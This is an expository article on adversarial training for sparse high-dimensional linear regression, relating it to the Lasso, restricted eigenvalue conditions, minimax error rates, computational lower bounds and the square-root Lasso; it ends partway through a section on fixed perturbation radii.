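# Adversarial training in high-dimensional sparse linear regression: error rates and the cost of robustness

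## The estimator and the errors it is judged by

Linear regression predicts a response, such as the height of a plant, from a weighted sum of input variables. The weights are called coefficients. Adversarial training imagines an attacker who may shift every training input by a small, bounded amount to make the prediction as wrong as possible, and it chooses the coefficients that give the smallest average squared error after that shift. The method comes from deep learning, where tiny deliberate changes to an input can ruin the output of an otherwise accurate network. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, count training on such altered inputs among the most effective defences. In a linear model, the procedure reduces to a short formula much like that of the Lasso, the standard method for regressions with many candidate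 inputs of which few matter.

A regression is called high-dimensional when it has more coefficients than observations. Such regressions are common in genetics. For example, *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues, 2024) predicts wheat traits from whole-genome data on 504 lines, and a genome has far more than 504 places where plants can differ.

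### The model and the min-max problem

Each of n observations consists of an input vector xᵢ with p entries and a response yᵢ, and the model is

yᵢ = xᵢ'β* + εᵢ, or y = Xβ* + ε for all observations at once,

where xᵢ'β* is the inner product of the inputs with the true coefficients, the rows of X are the input vectors, and the noise εᵢ has standard deviation σ. Here p is larger than n, but only s entries of β* differ from zero. Without that second fact the problem would be hopeless. If the rows of X are linearly independent, infinitely many coefficient vectors fit all n responses exactly, noise included, and least squares has no means of picking β* out of them.

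Xie and Huo (2024), in *High-dimensional (Group) Adversarial Training in Linear Regression*, work in this setting with Gaussian noise and a fixed X. They scale each column of X so that its root-mean-square value is at most one. This scaling gives the perturbation radius δ a unit. When the columns have root-mean-square value one, δ = 0.1 allows a shift of a tenth of an input's typical size.

The adversarial training estimate β̂ solves

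minimise over β: (1/n) Σ max over ‖Δᵢ‖ ≤ δ of (yᵢ − (xᵢ + Δᵢ)'β)².

Each observation has its own perturbation Δᵢ, with the same budget δ for all, and the responses are not perturbed. The inner maximum is taken after β is chosen, so the attacker knows the coefficients. The norm in the constraint is a modelling choice. Under ℓ∞-perturbation, all coordinates may move by up to δ at once, while under ℓ2-perturbation the Euclidean length of the whole change is at most δ.

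The term "robust regression" also refers to a different problem, in which an adversary can replace a fraction of the training observations with arbitrary values. Liu and Novikov (2024) study this model in *Robust Sparse Regression with Non-Isotropic Designs*, as does *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (2025). The remaining observations are clean, but the corrupted fraction imposes a minimum error that more data cannot remove. Adversarial training instead assumes a small change to every input and usually starts from uncorrupted data.

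### Removing the attacker from the formula

The inner maximum has an exact solution. Fix β, take one observation, and write r = y − x'β for its residual.

1. After a perturbation Δ the residual is r − Δ'β. However many coordinates Δ has, it affects the error only through the single number t = Δ'β.
2. The dual norm ‖β‖∗ is by definition the largest value of Δ'β over changes of norm at most one. With a budget of δ, then, t can take any value from −δ‖β‖∗ to δ‖β‖∗, both ends included.
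3. The squared error (r − t)² is a parabola in t that opens upwards, so its maximum over an interval lies at an end. The worse end is the one whose sign is opposite to that of r, and there the absolute residual equals |r| + δ‖β‖∗.

Squaring and averaging over the observations gives

(1/n) Σ (|yᵢ − xᵢ'β| + δ‖β‖∗)².

Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, prove it this way, using Hölder's inequality in the second step. The 2023 paper by Ribeiro and colleagues extends the argument to other convex losses, where the worst case is again at one of the two ends.

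The dual of the ℓ∞ norm is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of absolute coefficients, and the ℓ2 norm is its own dual. By the second step, the attacker's best move under ℓ∞-perturbation is to shift every coordinate by the full δ, in direction −sign(r)·sign(βⱼ) for coordinate j. Under ℓ2-perturbation, the best move is Δ = −δ·sign(r)·β/‖β‖₂, which is parallel to β. *A Novel Plug-and-Play Approach for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Maurya, Barik and Honorio, 2022) gives the move for an arbitrary norm and notes that either sign does equal damage if the residual is zero. The fast gradient sign method, a well-known attack on neural networks, applies the ℓ∞ move to a linear approximation of the network. Here the model is already linear, so the attack is exact.

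For example, suppose one observation has x = (2, 1) and y = 3, the coefficients are β = (3, −4), and δ = 0.1. The prediction is 6 − 4 = 2 and the residual is 1.

Under ℓ∞-perturbation, the change to the input that increases the residual most is (−0.1, +0.1). The input becomes (1.9, 1.1), the prediction falls to 5.7 − 4.4 = 1.3, and the residual grows to 1.7. This matches the formula, which gives 1 + 0.1 × 7 because ‖β‖₁ = 7. Under ℓ2-perturbation, the worst change is (−0.06, +0.08). The prediction falls only to 1.5, and the residual is 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.5 because ‖β‖₂ = 5.

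Other coefficient vectors also predict 2 at this input, and an ordinary least-squares criterion cannot tell them apart. The worst-case error can:

| β | ‖β‖₁ | ‖β‖₂ | Worst squared error, ℓ∞ | Worst squared error, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −4) | 7 | 5 | 2.89 | 2.25 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| (0.8, 0.4) | 1.2 | 0.894 | 1.254 | 1.187 |

The large coefficients in the first row give a large worst-case error under both attacks. Of all vectors with this prediction, the sparse vector (1, 0) has the smallest worst-case error under ℓ∞-perturbation, while (0.8, 0.4), which spreads the weight over both inputs, has the smallest under ℓ2-perturbation.

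The formula also makes the estimator easier to compute. Each term |yᵢ − xᵢ'β| + δ‖β‖∗ is convex in β and never negative, so its square is convex, and the min-max problem becomes a convex minimisation in which every local minimum is global. On the wheat data, the solver that Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues built around this structure converged in less than five minutes, while a general-purpose convex solver had not converged after a day.

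### Why ℓ∞ attacks favour sparse coefficients

Expanding the square for ℓ∞-perturbation gives three terms:

(1/n) Σ (yᵢ − xᵢ'β)² + 2δ‖β‖₁ · (1/n) Σ |yᵢ − xᵢ'β| + δ²‖β‖₁².

The first term is the usual squared error, the second is the ℓ1 norm of the coefficients multiplied by the average absolute residual, and the third is the squared ℓ1 norm. When δ is small, the third term matters little, and the other two are close to the Lasso criterion, squared error plus λ‖β‖₁. The user of the Lasso has to supply λ, while here the weight on ‖β‖₁ is 2δ times the average absolute residual, which rises and falls with the noise in the data.

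The ℓ1 norm produces exact zeros because it has a kink wherever a coefficient is zero. Moving βⱼ from zero to a small value t adds |t| to ‖β‖₁, so the penalty grows in proportion to |t|, and the move lowers the objective only if the residual term falls by more than the penalty grows. For a weakly related input it doesn't, and the coefficient stays at zero. The ℓ2 norm has no such kink once some other coefficient is nonzero. The same move then changes ‖β‖₂ by an amount of order t², which is negligible for small t, so almost any correlation with the residuals makes the coefficient nonzero.

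Xie and Huo (2024), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under ℓ∞-Perturbation*, confirm the pattern for large samples with a fixed number of coefficients. When a true coefficient is zero and δ shrinks like 1/√n, the limiting distribution of its ℓ∞-trained estimate can put positive probability on exactly zero. Training with perturbations in the ℓ2 norm, or in the other norms between ℓ1 and ℓ∞, does not have this property.

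### Three ways to be wrong

Researchers measure the error of β̂ in at least three ways, and a guarantee on one measure need not carry over to the others.

**Prediction error** is ‖X(β̂ − β*)‖²/n, the average squared difference between the fitted and true regression values at the unperturbed training inputs. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, point out that it is also an excess risk. If the noise were redrawn at the same inputs, the expected squared error of β̂ would exceed that of β* by this amount.

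**Estimation error** is the distance from β̂ to β* in the ℓ1 or ℓ2 norm. It matters to someone who wants to know which genes are involved in a trait and how strongly, not just to predict the trait.

**Adversarial risk** is the expected squared error on a new observation whose input an attacker may move within a stated radius. The derivation above applies to the new observation as well, so the adversarial risk of β equals the expectation of (|y − x'β| + δ‖β‖∗)². For Gaussian data this has an explicit form. In general, Ribeiro and Schön bound it from both sides. With R for the ordinary risk, the expected squared error without an attack,

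R + δ²‖β‖∗² ≤ adversarial risk ≤ (√R + δ‖β‖∗)².

The upper bound is at most twice the lower bound, so the ordinary risk and the norm of the estimated coefficients together determine the adversarial risk to within a factor of two. The true coefficients enter the bounds only through R. An estimate can equal β* and still have high adversarial risk if β* has a large norm.

Suppose two inputs always coincide, in the training data and in new data, with β* = (1, 0) and noise variance 1. The estimate (0, 1) has prediction error zero, yet its ℓ1 estimation error is 2: it has credited the wrong input with the entire effect. Its adversarial risk is fine, because its norm equals that of β*; for ℓ∞-perturbation with δ = 0.1 the bounds put both vectors between 1.01 and 1.21. Now take (51, −50). Its prediction error is zero as well. But its ℓ1 norm is 101, and an attacker who moves the two inputs apart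 by a little drives the risk to somewhere between 103 and 123. (The restricted eigenvalue condition, which limits how far X may shrink nearly sparse vectors, excludes duplicated inputs like these.)

A sensible estimate can have a much higher adversarial risk than ordinary risk. Ribeiro and Schön adapt an example with many weak features, in which the response y has variance 1 and each of p inputs equals y/√p plus independent noise of variance 1/p. Setting every coefficient to 1/√p averages out most of the noise when p is large, and the ordinary risk is 1/p. But the ℓ1 norm of those coefficients is √p, so the ℓ∞ adversarial risk is at least δ²p, which grows without limit as p increases. With p = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the ordinary risk is 0.0001 and the adversarial risk is just above 1, slightly worse than always predicting zero. An ℓ2 attack with the same δ leaves the risk below 0.0004. The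 comparison somewhat favors the ℓ2 case, because a shift of 0.01 in each of 10,000 coordinates has Euclidean length 1, a hundred times the ℓ2 budget.

### A radius that shrinks and a radius that does not

The symbol δ does two different jobs in this literature, and much confusion comes from running them together.

In the first, δ is a tuning parameter. The data are clean, the aim is to recover β* or the regression values Xβ*, and the attack is a way to produce a useful penalty. The penalty also pulls the estimate away from β*, so it has to shrink as the sample grows. Xie and Huo take δ proportional to √(log p / n) in their high-dimensional analysis. With p = 10,000, that square root is about 0.096 at n = 1,000 and about 0.0096 at n = 100,000. Stefansson and colleagues also let δ depend on n, and their error bounds go to zero only because δ does.

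In the second, δ describes a threat from an attacker who will tamper with inputs after the model is in use. The size of the tampering depends on the attacker, so collecting more training data does not reduce it. The question is then how low any linear predictor can make the adversarial risk, even one chosen with full knowledge of the distribution.

The coefficients that minimise adversarial risk can differ from the true coefficients β*. Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated with mean zero and variance 1, β* has 25 coefficients equal to one and the rest zero, and the attacker can move each coordinate by up to 0.3. The ℓ1 norm of β* is 25, so its adversarial risk is at least σ² + 0.09 × 625, or σ² + 56.25. Attacks on the inputs don't affect the zero vector's predictions, so its risk is only σ² + 25. Xing, Zhang and Cheng (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression*,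 studied the ℓ2 version with Gaussian inputs, measuring risk against the noiseless response. They found that β* remains the minimiser up to a certain attack radius, after which the best coefficients move away from it and eventually reach zero.

This also explains what goes wrong if δ stays fixed during training. With p held constant and n growing, the training criterion approaches the adversarial risk at that δ, so β̂ approaches the minimiser of that risk. This is the desired result for someone facing an attack of that size, but it can leave a bias in the estimate of β* that more data will not remove.

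Xie and Huo present their fast rate as a benefit in addition to robustness. This is true of the estimator at any given n, but the perturbations it is trained against shrink to zero as n grows, so the rate doesn't show that it protects against an attack of constant size. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, avoid this problem by using separate symbols for the training radius and the attacker's radius. The two need not be equal even when defence is the only goal, since in the 2023 experiments by Ribeiro and colleagues the training radius that worked best under attack was not always the radius of the attack.

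## The benchmark set by sparse regression, 1996 to 2011

Adversarial training under ℓ∞-perturbation has nearly the same criterion as the Lasso, so what statisticians had proved about the Lasso by 2011 is the benchmark for its error rates. Tibshirani introduced the method in 1996. The name is short for "least absolute shrinkage and selection operator", and as *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) explains, the method does both jobs: it pulls coefficients towards zero and drops some inputs altogether. The estimate β̂ minimises

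(1/n)‖y − Xβ‖² + λ‖β‖₁,

where ‖·‖ without a subscript is Euclidean length and the user picks the penalty level λ. Below, every column of X has root-mean-square value exactly one, and the noise is Gaussian unless the text says otherwise.

### From the criterion to a cone

The proof that the Lasso works is short, and Xie and Huo's proof for adversarial training takes the same approach. Later work builds on the version in *Simultaneous analysis of Lasso and Dantzig selector* (Bickel, Ritov and Tsybakov, 2008).

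Write v = β̂ − β* for the error and S for the set of s coordinates where β* is nonzero. Let ‖v_S‖₁ be the sum of |vⱼ| over S and ‖v_Sᶜ‖₁ the sum over all other coordinates. Since β̂ minimises the criterion, the criterion is no larger at β̂ than at β*. Substituting y = Xβ* + ε and cancelling ‖ε‖²/n gives the basic inequality:

‖Xv‖²/n ≤ (2/n) ε'Xv + λ(‖β*‖₁ − ‖β̂‖₁).

The left side is the prediction error. The term with ε doesn't average out to zero, because β̂ is computed from data that contain the noise, which makes v and ε dependent. Hölder's inequality, which also removed the attacker from the adversarial criterion, bounds this term by 2‖v‖₁ · ‖X'ε‖∞/n. The factor ‖X'ε‖∞ is the largest absolute entry of X'ε, and it measures the strongest chance alignment between the noise and any single input.

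The penalty must satisfy λ ≥ 4‖X'ε‖∞/n to dominate the alignment between the noise and the inputs. Each entry of X'ε/n is Gaussian with standard deviation σ/√n, and the largest of p such entries is of order σ√(log p / n). Bickel and colleagues set λ = 2Aσ√(log p / n) for a constant A > 2√2 and show that this penalty is large enough with probability at least 1 − p^(1 − A²/8). For A = 4, the chance of failure is at most 1/p. The penalty depends on the number of candidate inputs only through log p, which merely doubles when the number goes from 100 to 10,000.

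When the penalty dominates, the noise term is at most (λ/2)‖v‖₁. On S, the difference |β*ⱼ| − |β̂ⱼ| is at most |vⱼ|. Off S, β*ⱼ is zero and the difference is exactly −|vⱼ|. Putting these together,

‖Xv‖²/n ≤ (λ/2)(3‖v_S‖₁ − ‖v_Sᶜ‖₁).

The left side cannot be negative, so the error v lies in the cone of vectors satisfying ‖v_Sᶜ‖₁ ≤ 3‖v_S‖₁. At least a quarter of the error's ℓ1 norm therefore comes from the s relevant coordinates, regardless of the number of irrelevant inputs.

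### The restricted eigenvalue condition and the fast rate

When p exceeds n, some nonzero vectors v satisfy Xv = 0, so a small prediction error cannot rule out a large v in general. But the Lasso's error lies in the cone, and it is enough that X does not shrink vectors in the cone too much. The restricted eigenvalue condition asks for a γ > 0 such that

‖Xv‖/√n ≥ γ‖v‖₂ whenever ‖v_Sᶜ‖₁ ≤ 3‖v_S‖₁,

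for every set S of s coordinates, since nobody knows the right one beforehand. With the columns scaled as here, γ is at most one.

To use the condition, add (λ/2)‖v‖₁ to both sides of the last inequality:

‖Xv‖²/n + (λ/2)‖v‖₁ ≤ 2λ‖v_S‖₁.

Since v_S has only s entries, ‖v_S‖₁ ≤ √s‖v‖₂, and the condition turns this into ‖v_S‖₁ ≤ √s‖Xv‖/(γ√n). The squared quantity ‖Xv‖²/n is therefore at most 2λ√s/γ times its own square root. Dividing by the square root and squaring gives the first bound below, and feeding it back gives the other two:

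- prediction error: ‖Xv‖²/n ≤ 16A² σ² s log p / (γ² n)
- ℓ1 estimation error: ‖v‖₁ ≤ 16A σ s √(log p / n) / γ²
- ℓ2 estimation error: ‖v‖₂ ≤ 4A σ √(s log p / n) / γ²

The first line is the fast rate. The first two constants come from Bickel and colleagues, who obtain them under a slightly weaker condition that has ‖v_S‖₂ in place of ‖v‖₂. For the ℓ2 bound, they strengthen that condition and get a somewhat larger constant.

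Someone who knew S in advance could run least squares on those s inputs alone and get an expected prediction error of σ²s/n. The Lasso's bound is this error multiplied by log p, the conditioning factor 1/γ² and a numerical constant. The theorem holds at a fixed n for a fixed matrix. As Bickel and colleagues point out, it implies convergence as n grows only if the condition continues to hold with the same constant.

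### The slow rate

Without any condition on X, the basic inequality still gives something. Replace ‖v‖₁ in the noise term by the larger ‖β̂‖₁ + ‖β*‖₁. The terms in ‖β̂‖₁ then add up to something negative, and what remains is

‖Xv‖²/n ≤ (3/2)λ‖β*‖₁ = 3Aσ‖β*‖₁ √(log p / n).

This is the slow rate. It only requires β* to have a moderate ℓ1 norm, not to be sparse. But it falls like 1/√n, while the fast rate falls like 1/n.

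Take p = 10,000, ten true coefficients equal to one, σ = 1, A = 4 and the best conceivable value γ = 1:

| n | Slow-rate bound | Fast-rate bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.5 | 23.6 |
| 10,000 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| 100,000 | 1.2 | 0.24 |

If the inputs are uncorrelated, always predicting zero has an error of about 10, so both bounds are useless at n = 1,000. Their constants come from a series of inequalities chosen for convenience and are a poor guide to the error in any actual regression. Only the way the bounds scale with n, p and s is informative, and the same is true of the bounds on adversarial training that use the same argument.

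### Duplicate columns

Suppose the first two columns of X are identical, and let S = {1} and v = (1, −1, 0, …, 0). The vector v has equal ℓ1 mass on and off S, so it lies in the cone. Also, Xv = 0, so γ = 0.

Accurate estimation is then impossible, as in the earlier example of two coinciding inputs, because the data cannot show which input has the effect, and the effect can be arbitrarily large. Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2009), in *Minimax rates of estimation for high-dimensional linear regression over ℓq-balls*, consider the extreme case in which all p columns are identical. The worst-case ℓ2 error of any estimator is infinite, but prediction is easy because the responses depend on β* only through the sum of its entries, and this single number can be estimated with a squared error of order 1/n.

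The Lasso also predicts well with duplicate columns. Its fit depends on the first two coefficients only through their sum, and the smallest ℓ₁ norm that produces a given sum is |β₁ + β₂|, attained when the coefficients don't have opposite signs. The fitted values are therefore the same as if the second column were deleted. If the remaining columns satisfy the restricted eigenvalue condition, the prediction error has the fast rate even though γ = 0 for the full matrix. How the Lasso splits the sum between the two coefficients is arbitrary.

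Exact duplicates are a favorable case, however. Foygel and Srebro constructed a design and a β* with two nonzero entries for which the Lasso's prediction error falls no faster than 1/√n. Zhang, Wainwright and Jordan (2014) recount this result in *Lower bounds on the performance of polynomial-time algorithms for sparse linear regression*. The slow rate is therefore sometimes the Lasso's true rate, rather than a weakness of the proof.

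Bad designs also arise in natural problems. Bickel and colleagues give the example of approximating a function on the unit interval by step functions that jump at j/p, where a function with a few jumps is a natural sparse target. Neighbouring step functions differ only on an interval of length 1/p, so their columns are almost the same and γ is close to zero. Bickel and colleagues suggest requiring the condition only for the supports S that β* could plausibly have, such as those without very fine steps.

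### Designs that satisfy the condition

*Linear Functional Testing with General Loadings in Sparse Regression* (2026) notes that checking the condition on a given matrix is computationally hard. Statisticians rely instead on sufficient conditions or on assumptions about how the inputs were generated.

The simplest sufficient condition in the paper by Bickel and colleagues limits pairwise correlations. Their weaker version of the restricted eigenvalue condition holds for the Lasso's cone if every correlation between two columns is below 1/(7s) in absolute value. With s = 10, the limit is about 0.014, which is very strict. Even independent random columns have chance correlations of order √(log p / n), so they satisfy this condition only when n is at least of order s² log p.

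Raskutti and colleagues get by with far less for Gaussian inputs. Let the rows of X be independent draws from a normal distribution with covariance Σ, and let ρ be the largest variance of any input. With probability exponentially close to one in n, every vector v satisfies

‖Xv‖/√n ≥ ½‖Σ^(1/2)v‖₂ − 6√(ρ log p / n) · ‖v‖₁.

In the cone, ‖v‖₁ is at most 4√s‖v‖₂. So if the smallest eigenvalue of Σ is bounded away from zero, the second term is smaller than the first once n exceeds a constant times s log p, and the condition holds. This can happen even when the inputs are strongly correlated. For example, if every pair has correlation 0.5, the smallest eigenvalue of Σ is still 0.5, but the pairwise criterion fails.

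The constants are again loose, and Raskutti and colleagues remark that they did not try to sharpen them. With independent inputs, p = 10,000 and s = 10, the printed inequality guarantees a positive γ only for n above about 212,000, more than twenty times the number of coefficients. The useful part of the result is the order of the required sample size, s log p, which is also roughly where the fast-rate bound starts to be small.

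### No estimator can do much better

The minimax error is an absolute benchmark for the rate s log p / n. An estimator's worst-case error is its largest expected error over all β* with at most s nonzero entries, and the minimax error is the smallest worst-case error that any estimator can achieve, however long it takes to run.

Raskutti and colleagues prove a lower bound of order σ² s log(p/s) / n on the squared ℓ2 estimation error, assuming that ‖Xv‖/√n ≤ K‖v‖₂ for all v with at most 2s nonzero entries. Their proof reduces estimation to guessing which of a finite set of coefficient vectors generated the data.

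1. **Packing.** Consider vectors with exactly s nonzero entries, each of them +1 or −1. A counting argument finds at least exp((s/2) log(2(p − s)/s)) of these such that any two differ in at least s/2 places. For p = 10,000 and s = 10, that is about 3 × 10¹⁶ vectors. Rescale them so that any two are at least τ apart and at most √8·τ apart.
2. **Reduction to guessing.** Pick one of these M vectors at random as β*. If an estimator always came within τ/2 of the truth, one could name the vector by choosing the candidate nearest to the estimate. So if nobody can name it reliably, the estimator must often be off by τ/2 or more.
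3. **Limited information.** Two candidates β and β' give responses whose distributions differ by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of ‖X(β − β')‖²/(2σ²), which is at most 4nK²τ²/σ². The data therefore carry at most this much information about which vector was picked.
4. **Fano's inequality.** With information I about a choice among M equally likely candidates, any guess is wrong with probability at least 1 − (I + log 2)/log M. Take τ² = σ² s log(2(p − s)/s) / (64K²n). Then I is at most an eighth of log M, and the guess fails at least a quarter of the time.

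The expected squared error is then at least (1/4)(τ²/4), which has the stated order. Each choice of s inputs out of p is a candidate model, and the logarithm of the number of such models is of order s log(p/s). The bound is therefore of order σ² times this logarithm, divided by the sample size.

For prediction error, the same argument also needs an assumption that keeps the candidates separated after multiplication by X. If ‖Xv‖/√n ≥ L‖v‖₂ for all vectors v with at most 2s nonzero entries, the lower bound is a constant times (L²/K²) σ² s log(p/s) / n. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because the minimax prediction error is only of order σ²/n when all columns of X are identical.

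The Lasso's rate has log p where the lower bound has log(p/s). For p = 10,000 and s = 10 these are 9.2 and 6.9, and they stay within a factor of two of each other as long as s is at most √p. The Lasso is therefore usually called minimax optimal, but this claim is only about orders of magnitude, on designs where γ, K and L stay bounded. The constant is 1/1,024 in the lower bound proved above and 256 in the Lasso's upper bound on squared ℓ2 error with A = 4, so even for γ = K = 1 the constants differ by a factor of about 260,000. The same reservations apply when a paper on adversarial training calls a rate minimax optimal in this sense.

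### What speed seems to cost

In principle, a sparse estimator can avoid the factor 1/γ² in the Lasso's prediction bound. The most direct one tries every set of s inputs, runs least squares on each and keeps the best fit. Raskutti and colleagues show that its prediction error is at most 81σ² s log(p/s) / n with high probability for any X, even if some inputs are duplicates. But for p = 10,000 and s = 10, it would have to try about 2.7 × 10³³ sets.

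The Lasso replaces this search with a convex problem, but it can miss the true coefficients. Raskutti and colleagues give a small noiseless example with three inputs and two observations, where the columns of X are (1, 2), (−2, −3) and (−1, −3). If β* = (1, 0, 0), the responses are (1, 2), and a search over single inputs finds β*. The Lasso does not, because the vector (0, −1/3, −1/3) fits the responses equally well and has a smaller ℓ1 norm, 2/3 instead of 1.

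Their example depends on columns of unequal length. Such an example is impossible when the columns have equal length and there is a single true input, because by the triangle inequality a combination of other columns can reproduce the true one only if the absolute values of its coefficients sum to at least one. With two true inputs, it is possible even when the lengths are equal. Let x₁ and x₂ be orthogonal columns of the same length, both with coefficient one, so the coefficients have an ℓ1 norm of 2. The sum x₁ + x₂ is √2 times as long as either column. Add three more columns of the same length that point almost along x₁ + x₂, with deviations in different directions that cancel. These three reproduce x₁ + x₂ with an ℓ1 norm only a little above √2, and the Lasso selects all three wrong inputs.

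Zhang and colleagues asked whether some other fast algorithm could avoid the dependence on γ. Assuming that NP is not contained in P/poly, they show that for certain designs it cannot, at least among estimators that return vectors with at most s nonzero entries. (The assumption is somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP but widely believed. It rules out polynomial-time solutions to NP-complete problems even with the help of a hint that depends only on the input's length.) For any small a > 0 there are sparsity levels s and matrices with a restricted eigenvalue close to a prescribed γ on which every such polynomial-time estimator has a worst-case prediction error of at least

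c σ² s^(1−a) log p / (γ² n).

A Lasso estimate cut down to its s largest entries attains nearly this rate, so the bound is close to tight. (The paper's displayed definition of the condition has γ where its bounds fit γ²; the formula above uses γ as defined earlier.)

The construction encodes the exact cover problem in the top half of X. This NP-hard problem asks for a selection from a list of three-element subsets that covers every item exactly once. Each column stands for a subset, so a sparse vector that fits the top rows well gives a solution. The bottom half of X contains Gaussian rows scaled down to order γ. An estimator that cannot solve the exact cover problem has to rely on these bottom rows, where the signal is weak, and it makes errors in β of relative size 1/γ. The top rows are not scaled down, so they carry those errors into the prediction error without shrinking them.

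The theorem does not cover the plain Lasso, which may return more than s nonzero entries, or any other method that predicts with a dense vector. It also concerns specially built matrices, so it does not imply that a typical ill-conditioned dataset is this hard.

Lin, Mirrokni and Woodruff (2026), in *The Condition-Number Barrier in Sparse Least Squares*, study how many nonzero coefficients an efficient algorithm needs to fit a given response vector almost as well as the best coefficient vector with k nonzero entries. Let κ be the restricted condition number, the ratio of the largest to the smallest value of ‖Xv‖² over sparse unit vectors v. Axiotis and Sviridenko had found an efficient algorithm that needs on the order of kκ nonzeros, and conjectured that no efficient algorithm could improve on the linear dependence on κ. Assuming a form of the Small-Set Expansion Hypothesis, Lin and colleagues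 prove this for least squares by showing that no randomised polynomial-time algorithm can succeed with order kκ^(1−a) nonzeros, for any fixed a > 0. An automated system at Google based on the Gemini model first found the proof.

The hypothesis is that no efficient algorithm can tell whether a network contains a group of nodes of a certain size with few links to the outside, or whether every group of that size has nearly all its links going outside. Lin and colleagues give each node a coefficient. Some rows of the regression penalise differences between the coefficients of linked nodes, and others pull every coefficient towards the same positive value. A sparse vector can fit well if its nonzero entries are on a group with few outside links, because only those links join a large coefficient to a zero. Finding a good sparse fit would therefore show whether such a group exists.

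This theorem is about optimisation and involves no true β* or random noise, so it does not show that the factor 1/γ² in the Lasso's statistical error is necessary. The matrices in the hard instances have full column rank, so the instances are not high-dimensional. Ordinary least squares fits the responses perfectly with all coefficients equal, and the difficulty is in using only a few of them. Both this paper and that of Zhang and colleagues show that bad conditioning hurts fast algorithms in a way that it doesn't hurt exhaustive search.

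Both results are conditional. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the related Unique Games Conjecture (*OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026). The Small-Set Expansion Hypothesis implies that conjecture, but the converse is not known, so the proof does not make the result of Lin and colleagues unconditional.

### A penalty that does not depend on the noise

The fast rate relies on setting λ = 2Aσ√(log p / n), which depends on the noise level σ. In practice σ is unknown, and it is hard to estimate when p is much larger than n, because a flexible enough model leaves no residuals to estimate it from. One can guess a cautious upper bound, or estimate σ with a first Lasso and use that estimate in a second.

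Belloni, Chernozhukov and Wang (2010), in *Square-Root Lasso*, remove the problem by taking the square root of the squared-error term. Their estimator minimises

‖y − Xβ‖/√n + λ‖β‖₁.

To see why this helps, recall that λ has to dominate the noise's chance alignment with the inputs, which is the gradient of the error term at β*. For the Lasso that gradient is −2X'ε/n, and it doubles when σ doubles. For the square-root version it is

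−(X'ε/n) / (‖ε‖/√n).

Now σ multiplies both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. If the shape of the noise distribution is known, the distribution of this ratio given X is also known, and one can simulate it to find how large λ must be. A method with this property is called pivotal. For Gaussian noise, Belloni and colleagues also give the formula λ = cΦ⁻¹(1 − α/(2p))/√n, where Φ⁻¹ is the normal quantile function, and recommend c = 1.1 and α = 0.05. With p = 10,000 and n = 1,000, this gives λ ≈ 0.16, whatever the units of the response.

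The constant c is the factor by which the penalty exceeds the noise. It determines the width of the cone, because the 3 in the cone inequality becomes (c + 1)/(c − 1), which is 3 when c = 2 and 21 at the recommended c = 1.1. The smaller penalty shrinks the coefficients less, but the restricted eigenvalue condition must then hold on a much larger set of vectors.

Under that condition the estimator has an ℓ2 error of order σ√(s log p / n), the same as a Lasso tuned with the true σ. The error still depends on σ, but the user does not need to know σ. Belloni and colleagues also drop the assumption of Gaussian noise. If the noise and the inputs have bounded moments of some order q > 2, the same λ works for large n, provided p grows more slowly than n^((q−2)/2). With eight moments, p can grow almost as fast as n³. The problem remains convex, and standard conic solvers can solve it.

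Unless it fits the data perfectly, the square-root Lasso solution also solves the Lasso with a penalty equal to 2λ times the root-mean-square residual. Its penalty therefore adapts to the noise in nearly the same way as in adversarial training under ℓ∞-perturbation, where the penalty depends on the average absolute residual instead.

### The same estimator as robust regression

Two years before Belloni and colleagues, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, had arrived at this criterion from a worst-case problem. They let an adversary change each column of X, that is, all the values of one input, by a vector of Euclidean length at most cⱼ. The estimator minimises the largest resulting residual norm, and their theorem is that for every β

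max ‖y − (X + Δ)β‖ = ‖y − Xβ‖ + Σ cⱼ|βⱼ|.

The proof resembles the one for adversarial training. Changing column j by dⱼ subtracts βⱼdⱼ from the residual vector, so by the triangle inequality the changes can increase its norm by at most the sum of the cⱼ|βⱼ|. The adversary reaches this maximum by choosing dⱼ = −cⱼ·sign(βⱼ)·u, where u is the residual vector divided by its length. Each βⱼdⱼ then points opposite to the residual, so subtracting it lengthens the residual by cⱼ|βⱼ|.

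Setting every cⱼ to λ√n and dividing by √n gives the square-root Lasso. Xu and colleagues describe their result as a result about the Lasso because the squared and unsquared criteria have the same solutions after a change of λ. But that change depends on the residuals, so the criteria are not interchangeable when one has to choose λ before seeing the data.

Under this equivalence, the tuning parameter λ also sets the size of the input changes that the estimator protects against. A column has length √n, so λ = 0.16 protects against changes with a root-mean-square size of 16% of a typical input value. Belloni and colleagues chose this level to control noise in the responses, not to protect against tampering. It also falls as data accumulate, and the same formula gives 1.6% at n = 100,000.

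The ℓ1 norm appears here because each column has its own budget. If the adversary has a single budget for the whole matrix, measured by the square root of the sum of all squared changes, the penalty is a multiple of ‖β‖₂ and the solution is generally not sparse. The adversary of Xu and colleagues also divides each column's budget among the observations in proportion to their residuals, so the worst-fitted observations change the most. Adversarial training instead bounds the change to each row, with the same δ for every observation.

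## What a fixed perturbation radius costs in accuracy, from 2020

The Lasso theory describes how fast an estimate approaches β*, but β* may not be the best vector to use against an attack of fixed radius δ. If the analyst already knows β* and the distribution of the inputs, there is nothing left to estimate, so any accuracy a robust predictor loses is due to robustness alone.

### The formula for Gaussian inputs

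Let x be normal with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, and write ‖v‖_Σ = √(v'Σv) for the standard deviation of x'v. Xing and colleagues measure prediction error against the noiseless response x'β*. The worst attack adds δ‖β‖∗ to the absolute error, as in the training criterion, making it |x'(β − β*)| + δ‖β‖∗.

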